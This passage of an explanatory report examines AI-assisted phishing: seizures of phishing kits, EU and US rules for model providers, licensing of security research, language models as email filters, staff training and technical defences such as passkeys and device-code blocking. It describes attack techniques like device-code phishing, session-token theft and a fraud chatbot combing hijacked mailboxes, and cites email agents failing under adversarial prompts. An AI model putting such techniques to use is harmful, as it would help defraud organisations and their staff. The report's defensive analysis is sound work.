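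In June 2026, three months after the seizure, Microsoft's estimate of the number of Tycoon 2FA messages was still 92% below the monthly average for the second half of 2025. But customers may have moved to other kits, since Microsoft describes criminals switching to alternatives such as Tycoon 2FA after earlier takedowns.

Researchers would need to follow customers from one service to the next and count their attacks before and after a seizure to measure its effect. The number of domains seized is not a measure of that effect. A domain costs a few dollars, but a developer or a reputation among criminals takes longer to replace, so arresting a developer may hinder a service more than seizing several hundred websites. Microsoft links its recent actions to arrests in Egypt and Nigeria and says the developer of RaccoonO365 is among those arrested.

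Moving quickly can harm people outside the case. In 2014, Microsoft obtained control of domains belonging to No-IP, a company that helps customers reach their home computers over the internet. Some customers had used the domains for malware, but the seizure also cut off many legitimate users until Microsoft returned them. A judge who hears only the plaintiff is unlikely to notice such a problem in advance.

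### What regulation asks of model providers

The criminal offences cover people who make or use tools for crime. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies that develop AI models, and it applies to fraud in two ways.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use deliberately deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions, if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The European Commission's guidelines give the example of a chatbot that imitates a friend or relative to carry out a scam. The ban's administrative fines are unlikely to deter fraudsters who already risk prison, so it matters more for companies that sell such systems openly.

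The other route is through general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Since August 2025, their developers have had to document the models and publish a summary of the training data, with some exceptions for open-weight models. Developers of models that pose a "systemic risk" must also test for dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. The act presumes a systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026.

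That threshold leaves out small models that are good enough for phishing. A common estimate of training compute is 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens in the training text. For a model with 14 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, this gives

6 × (14 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²³

or about a twelfth of the threshold. The largest models in the Braunschweig experiment had 14 billion parameters. The Commission can classify a model as a systemic risk on other grounds, but it has little reason to do so for a model that merely writes good emails.

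A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can meet their duties. Its safety chapter names four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The code describes harmful manipulation as aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions, so a developer could follow it carefully and still do little about smaller-scale social engineering, such as a forged invoice sent to a medium-sized company. An automated romance scam with a million victims would be more likely to fall within its scope.

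In the United States, wire fraud is a crime whether a person or a model writes the message. The Federal Trade Commission's impersonation rule, in force since April 2024, also lets the agency seek civil penalties from those who falsely pose as a business or government body, which many pretexts involve. The agency proposed two extensions that are not in the 2024 rule. One would cover the impersonation of private individuals. The other would cover companies that supply the means of impersonation while knowing, or having reason to know, that a customer will use them for that purpose. The second would matter most for model providers, since it could make them responsible for customers whose purpose they should have recognised.

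Three major federal proposals on advanced AI were before Congress in early December 2026: Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. None is law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act draft would make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. A scam that works as the user planned may not count as an unintended action, so this provision might not cover most fraud. All three proposals also focus on the most advanced models, which social engineers rarely need.

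Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports an amendment of 19 October to the British government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would help the government learn how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. The details depend on later legislation and consultation. The amendment could improve the evidence about attacks on companies, but it does not create a duty to stop fraud.

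### Vetting, licensing and restricted publication

Some of these gaps would matter less if criminals could not get the toolkits. The case for restricting them starts with the reasoning behind Article 6, that a trade in criminal tools makes crimes easier to commit and is worth stopping at its source. Ready-made kits do allow people with little skill to attack others. Vetting can also keep out unwanted customers, and some criminals vet their own buyers. The operator of Tycoon 2FA refused to sell access to Microsoft's investigators unless a trusted intermediary vouched for them.

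The operator could do this because his kit ran as a service. Anyone can already download SET or Gophish, so if their developers began vetting users, a criminal could still use an old version or a copy that someone else had published. Models also make it easier to write a replacement, as the developers of EvilTokens found. Restrictions on new toolkits would therefore delay inexperienced criminals more than experienced ones.

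Germany's experience gives this objection some support. Two years after section 202c took effect, The Register (2009) judged that it had not reduced the spread of hacker tools anywhere and had created legal uncertainty. The article doesn't count tools before and after the law, so it is weak evidence about their spread. The complaint about uncertainty has lasted longer, and Petersen, Dönnebrink and colleagues (2026), in *Reform des Computerstrafrechts*, a white paper by Germany's computer science society, still criticise the section despite the constitutional court's narrow reading. They describe volunteers who are afraid to report security flaws directly, so they go through a government agency or the Chaos Computer Club, which then receive more reports than they can easily handle. Much of this fear comes from the laws on access rather than tools, under which a court convicted an IT expert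 who had examined a flaw in a company's software. Germany's governing parties have promised legal certainty for security research.

Britain is considering a legal defence for security researchers that would be close to a licence, though for access to computers rather than for toolkits. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* describes the proposal, based on what people briefed on it said in May 2026. The defence would cover only scanning internet-connected systems, and only British nationals accredited by the UK Cyber Security Council. About 300 people hold that accreditation, 0.4% of a workforce of nearly 70,000. They would have to do the work personally and stop as soon as they found a flaw, before confirming it was real. The plan did not address whether a test by an AI agent counts as personal work.

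The government reasonably fears that a broad defence would also give criminals an excuse, but accreditation is a poor way to separate criminals from honest researchers, many of whom work alone or for small companies. The cyber policy consultant Jen Ellis told The Record that such requirements would "criminalise the individual, not the act". British companies also complain that competitors in Germany and elsewhere work under less restrictive laws. But German researchers complain about their own law too, perhaps because these offences are difficult to draft.

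Other critics argue that strict laws hurt defenders more than attackers. According to evidence submitted to the UK Parliament, companies may turn to security services abroad. A supporter of reform told Computer Weekly that hostile groups already use AI to find software flaws, so discouraging defenders from using it widens the attackers' lead. Both arguments are stronger for software flaws than for social engineering. A company can already authorise a phishing test of its own staff, and its defenders seldom need to examine other people's systems to prepare one.

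Licensing would do more damage to research on social engineering. Reserving such tools for accredited professionals could have stopped Maroni's thesis and the Braunschweig experiment, while criminals would have continued their own experiments without publishing the results. An exemption for universities would help, but would leave out independent researchers and place more responsibility on ethics boards, which some universities lack.

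Restricted publication is a less drastic option, in which researchers publish all their results and an outline of their methods but give the working code only to people whose identity and purpose they have checked. This makes the experiments harder to repeat, but readers can still check many of the conclusions. For example, they can see the error in Kim and colleagues' abstract without the code. Withholding code is more useful the more work the code would save an attacker, so it is least useful for code that only connects a public model to a public search engine.

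Hosted toolkits offer the best opportunity for vetting customers. A company that runs phishing exercises as a service can refuse to send messages to any domain until its owner confirms the test. Honest customers can usually get this confirmation easily, and the company does not have to judge their character. An open-source toolkit can include the same check, but a criminal can remove it from their copy.

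British police also want powers to restrict people instead of tools. Under proposed Cybercrime Risk Orders, courts could impose conditions on a suspect during an investigation, and a suspect who broke them could go to prison. *Police Chiefs Cite TfL Hack in Push for Cybercrime Risk Orders* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the orders are due in late 2027 or early 2028. Police cite the case of two men sentenced in July for the 2024 attack on London's transport authority. One was 17 when police arrested him, and he broke his bail conditions twice. Existing serious crime prevention orders do not apply to minors. The new orders would leave researchers free to use their tools, but they could restrict people who have not been convicted. The security consultant Adam Pilton doubts that they would work against skilled offenders, who could hide their online activity from most officers.

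## Checks that work when access controls fail

Controls on models, tools and data won't stop every attacker, and publishing less about staff only makes pretexts harder to build, so some deceptive messages will still arrive. An organisation can try to filter them out, train employees to recognise the rest, and arrange sign-ins and payments so that an employee who believes a false message gives little away.

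### A language model as a mail filter

Heiding and colleagues, who reported the phishing trial with 101 volunteers, also tested whether language models can recognise phishing emails. They gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the sender's address, subject and text of 381 emails and asked how likely each email was to be suspicious. They set the threshold for an alarm at 50%.

| Emails | Number | Flagged by GPT-4o | Flagged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
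|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 18 | 11% | 0% |
| Machine-written, from the trial | 51 | 15% | 100% |
| Machine-written, to invented people | 250 | 18% | 100% |
| Everyday phishing | 53 | 69% | 81% |
| Written by experts | 9 | 55% | 100% |

Claude flagged 97.25% of the 363 phishing emails, while GPT-4o flagged only about 26%. The paper calls Claude's figure "detection accuracy", but the figure leaves out the legitimate emails.

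Claude's result is less general than it looks because 301 of the 363 phishing emails came from the researchers' own tool and followed the same template. Claude often gave the sender's address as a reason for suspicion, so it may not have relied much on the wording. It missed ten of the 53 everyday phishing emails, which are closer to what most companies receive. Some of the 53 date from 2007 and may have been in its training data, which should have made them easier to recognise.

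The model is also old. GitLab's *Remove Claude Sonnet 3.5 due to Anthropic deprecation and retirement* (2025) concerns the June 2024 version, which Anthropic planned to retire in October 2025, four months before the paper appeared in February 2026.

In an earlier round of tests, with five models and 20 emails, the models caught more phishing when the researchers asked whether an email was suspicious than when they asked what its purpose was. The paper's introduction states that asking about suspicion did not increase false alarms, but its results section reports "extensive false positives" for one of the five models, Mistral. In *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026), email agents failed more than 97% of the time under the worst valid instructions the researchers could devise. A company that rewrites its filter's instructions should therefore test the filter again.

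### What 18 legitimate emails can show

Claude raised no false alarms, but it had only 18 chances to do so. If a filter's true false-alarm rate is *p*, the chance that it raises none in *n* legitimate emails is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 95% confidence, the highest rate still compatible with a clean result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 18 emails, *p* is 3/18, or 16.7%. A company that receives 10,000 legitimate emails a day could face up to about 1,670 false alarms daily. The approximation is slightly high for small samples; the exact formula gives about 1,530. Checking 1,670 emails at one minute each would take about 28 hours of work a day.

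The true rate of false alarms may be far lower. To show that it is no higher than 0.1%, or ten a day, the researchers would have needed a test of about 3,000 legitimate emails with no errors. Those emails would also have to resemble the company's mail. The 18 in the test came from the researchers' inboxes, which probably contain few invoices or enquiries from strangers.

Large organisations need even lower false-alarm rates. HealthTech's *Out Phishing* (2025) reports that UC San Diego Health, a Californian hospital system, receives about 30 million emails a month and blocks half of them. If a second filter checked the remaining 15 million and wrongly flagged 0.1%, staff would have 15,000 false alarms a month. The article estimates that a filter with a 99.9% success rate could also let through about 15,000 potentially malicious emails. This estimate seems to count all the blocked mail as potentially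 malicious, although much of it was probably ordinary spam.

### Newer models and larger samples

In *JEV vs. LLMs*, Malik, Ahmad and Khalid (2026) compared four newer systems on 1,500 emails. The best, Jev 1.13, returns a decision and a confidence value instead of written text. It caught 725 of the 740 phishing emails (98%), about the same share as Claude, but it also flagged about 290 of the 760 legitimate emails. At that rate, 10,000 legitimate emails would produce around 3,800 false alarms.

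This is weak evidence about filters in practice, because the systems did not receive the text of the messages, only the sender, the subject and a few summary features such as the number of spelling mistakes and an urgency score. A model that can read the whole email should do better. The result still shows why a catch rate means little by itself, since a filter that flagged every email would catch all the phishing.

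Giving language models more context seems to help them detect phishing with fewer false alarms. Al Barwani, Amara Korba and Anwar (2026), in *User-Centric Phishing Detection*, report that the models often raise too many false alarms when they judge an email without other information. Their system also retrieves some of the recipient's earlier legitimate emails and checks the reputation of any links. With this information, Llama4-Scout raised 66.7% fewer false alarms on emails from public and institutional sources. The practical benefit of this relative reduction depends on how many false alarms there were before. The method also needs access to employees' old mail, which makes the filter a more attractive target.

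Neither 2026 study tested a leading model on everything an organisation receives. Privacy is a bigger obstacle than cost, because a realistic test requires thousands of real emails and someone to read and label them. Cost is unlikely to be the reason, since Heiding and colleagues put the price of screening 1,000 emails at $3 to $9, and Jev needed less than two cents.

A company can reduce the harm of false alarms by having the filter add a warning to suspicious emails instead of blocking them, so that a wrongly flagged invoice still reaches the bookkeeper. But if a tenth of her mail carries warnings, she will probably stop reading them.

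### Fluent writing and older filters

Many people learned to recognise phishing by its bad grammar, and some filters look for similar signs. Proofpoint, a company that sells email security, argues that language models are removing these signs. The Hacker News' *Generative AI Is Erasing Behavioral Tells, Weakening Behavior-Only Detection, Proofpoint Reports* (2026) describes an example that Proofpoint presented at its conference. An attacker wrote to more than 30 estate agents at the same company, each time from a different account and about a different property. Every exchange ended with an invitation to a video meeting.

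A filter that looks for repeated text would have found no matches. The article shows that a model could easily have written the emails, but not that one did. Proofpoint also benefits from the conclusion, because it sells a filter that examines a message's purpose.

Independent tests partly support the claim. In *SoK*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran five academic and five industrial detectors on human-written and machine-written emails. They scored each with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one no better than chance. Nine of the ten scored lower on the machine-written emails. SecureNet, the best detector on human-written phishing, fell from 0.78 on those emails to 0.53 on the machine-written ones.

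The two sets of emails came from different sources, so they may have differed in other ways. A second comparison avoids this problem by using the same 1,600 phishing messages, rewritten by three different procedures. The detectors' results changed significantly with the procedure, so wording affects these detectors even when the underlying deception stays the same.

The results also varied with the model that wrote the emails. SecureNet caught 7.4% of one model's phishing emails, while another detector, XGBoost, caught 87.8%. Their overall scores on that material were almost identical, at about 0.20, so XGBoost must also have flagged far more legitimate mail. Chen, Wu and colleagues recommend building detectors around a message's purpose and the action it requests, which is similar to Proofpoint's advice.

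Commercial filters may have the same weakness. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) cites earlier work in which several traditional filters, including Gmail's and Proofpoint's, were substantially less accurate on emails that a language model had rephrased.

Evidence also suggests that criminals use models in this way. *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds* (Wang, 2025) is Columbia University's summary of a study by researchers from two American universities and Barracuda, another seller of email security. The researchers cautiously estimated that in April 2025 models had written at least 51% of the spam in the data, but only 14% of the business email compromise. Attackers used the models to polish their text and produce several versions of the same message. The 14% figure is more relevant to targeted fraud, and it has probably risen since. Neither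 figure measures how many of the emails got past a filter.

### What training achieves

Most large employers also train staff to recognise phishing, often by sending simulated attacks and showing a short lesson to anyone who clicks. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of this training at UC San Diego Health. The hospital system randomly assigned 19,789 employees to one of four kinds of lesson or to a control group that saw only an error page after clicking. Each employee then received one simulated phishing email a month for eight months in 2023.

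Training reduced the average click rate by 1.7 percentage points, from about 13.8% to 12.0%. After adjusting for the difficulty of each email and other factors, the researchers found that training lowered the odds of a click by 9.5%, with a 95% interval of 5% to 14%. This effect was small compared with the differences between emails. Fewer than 2% of employees clicked on a message about an Outlook password, while 31% clicked on one about holiday policy. Over the eight months, 56% of employees clicked at least once.

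More than half of the visits to a lesson ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of the lessons. Those who finished an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of later clicking than those who received one but did not finish it, though the difference may partly reflect who chooses to finish. The study found no link between clicks and how recently someone had completed the mandatory annual security course.

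Other large studies disagree about whether training helps at all. Ho and colleagues cite a 15-month experiment by Lain and colleagues with 14,000 employees, in which trained employees clicked more often than untrained ones. In a smaller follow-up, training helped a little, but no more than emails warning of consequences for future mistakes. The benefit may therefore come mainly from the reminder. That would fit the experiment with automated phone calls, where a warning shortly beforehand also helped.

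*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analyses 17 simulated phishing campaigns that a university sent to 19,341 staff between 2016 and 2020. People who had clicked on one email had a 20% chance of clicking on the next, compared with 9% for everyone else. Most of this gap arose because some people are generally more likely to click. After adjusting for that, the researchers estimate that a click and the lesson that followed it raised the chance of another click by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. They suggest that people may become bolder when a mistake has no consequences. Since everyone who clicked saw a lesson, the data can't separate the effect of the lesson from that of the click.

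The design of the lesson seemed to matter. Pages that appealed to emotion or explained how to report an email largely removed the increase, while pages that marked the warning signs in the email slightly enlarged it. The hospital experiment gives little support to the finding about warning signs. Averaged over its ten emails, the click rate was 12.0% for employees whose static lesson highlighted such signs and 12.2% for those whose static lesson was generic.

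*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports a more favourable result, with continuous simulations reducing susceptibility by 52% within six to eight months. The paper acknowledges that its design did not rule out every other explanation. For example, about a quarter of employees were on leave in any given week during one period, and people who are away click less. The hospital experiment is better evidence of training's effect because it compared randomly assigned groups over the same months.

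The hospital and university results also predate most machine-written phishing. Lessons about spelling mistakes have presumably become less useful since then, but teaching people how to report an email should stay useful for longer.

### Sign-ins that work only on the genuine site

Some safeguards work even if the employee believes a fraudulent message. A passkey or hardware security key, for example, ties each sign-in to a website's address. When an employee sets one up, her device creates two linked keys. The website stores the public key, and the private key stays in her device or password manager. At each sign-in, the website sends a random challenge, the browser adds the site's address, and the device signs the response with the private key for that address.

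An imitation of the site has a different address, so the device has no key for it. The employee never types the key, so she can't be talked into entering it on the wrong page. This defeats ordinary password theft as well as kits such as Tycoon 2FA that also capture login codes.

Phishing-resistant authentication doesn't help if malware steals the session token after a genuine sign-in, if the account still accepts a password as a fallback, or if a caller persuades the help desk to register a new device. It also has no effect on an email that asks a bookkeeper to pay a false invoice, because she is authorized to sign in.

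For staff, most of the work comes at the start, when they have to register a device and a spare. Someone also has to help those who lose both. Shared computers and old software can cause problems too. After setup, signing in is usually quicker than typing a password and a code.

### Blocking device-code sign-in

EvilTokens customers used device-code phishing, which abuses the sign-in for TVs and printers. It gets around passkeys because the victim signs in on the genuine page. The usual advice to check the web address doesn't help either, because the address is correct.

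An organisation can block this type of sign-in for everyone who doesn't need it. Okta (2026), which sells sign-in software, and Microsoft (2025) both recommend this. The two companies compete, and Okta also argues that its own design makes the attack harder, so their agreement on the remedy is more convincing than either recommendation alone.

The block stops the technique for every account it covers, however persuasive the message is, but attackers can still use other techniques. Okta and Proofpoint have seen signs that some attackers moved from fake sign-in pages to device codes, and they could easily move back, so an organisation needs passkeys as well.

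Most office workers would never notice a block on device codes, but it can disrupt meeting-room screens, other shared equipment and some programmers' tools. The IT department therefore has to find out who uses the codes before it blocks them. It can then allow exceptions for particular accounts or locations.

### Withdrawing a stolen session

If an attacker gets in, the organisation can cancel the session tokens, since changing the password may not lock the attacker out. In the campaign Microsoft described in February 2025, the attackers searched hijacked mailboxes for words such as "password" and used those mailboxes to send more phishing emails to the victims' colleagues. In July 2026, Microsoft linked these attackers to the Russian group Midnight Blizzard.

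Administrators can revoke the tokens that renew a session, which forces the user to sign in again. But a token that already grants access may keep working until it expires, often for about an hour. The attackers in this campaign also used stolen tokens to register their own device, so administrators have to remove unfamiliar devices too.

Revocation can't recover emails that the attacker has already copied. The EvilTokens chatbot could find opportunities for fraud in a mailbox within minutes, so revoking a session the next morning may only prevent further theft. Microsoft recommends rules that automatically block risky sign-ins or require another check. These rules sometimes flag legitimate sign-ins, for instance when employees travel, and employees whose sessions are revoked have to sign in again on every device.

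A fast response also depends on someone noticing the attack. In the university campaigns that Hydari and colleagues studied, staff reported only 5.6% of the simulated emails and clicked on 12.5%. An employee who fears punishment for clicking may keep quiet, which gives the attacker more time.

### Confirming payment changes by another route

None of these sign-in measures protects a company whose supplier has lost control of its mailbox. The attacker can then send new bank details from the supplier's real address, possibly as a reply in a real conversation. The bookkeeper can still prevent the fraud by calling the supplier before she changes the bank details. She has to use a number from an existing contract or the company's own records, because the attacker may control any number in the email.

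This check also works against an imitated voice, since the bookkeeper makes the call herself. It fails if the company stored a false number earlier, if the person who answers is part of the fraud, or if the supplier is new and the company has no independent contact details. It also doesn't protect someone who willingly sends money to a romance scammer.

Calling to confirm a change of bank details takes a few minutes and sometimes delays a payment. If a company handles 200 changes a year and each call takes ten minutes, the calls take about 33 hours, or roughly $1,150 at the average American wage that Heiding and colleagues used. The FBI received 24,768 complaints about business email compromise in 2025, with reported losses of about $3.05 billion, according to The Hacker News. That averages about $123,000 per complaint, so the calls would pay for themselves if they prevented one such loss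 in 107 years. Victims are more likely to report large losses than small ones, but preventing even a $10,000 loss would pay for more than eight years of calls.

A rule that covers only changes of bank details would miss requests for new payments, such as those in the August 2026 emails that impersonated executives. Large or unusual payments need the same check, with a call to the executive who apparently requested them. Managers have to accept these calls without complaint, even when they are in a hurry, because an employee who expects to be told off for checking may pay without calling.
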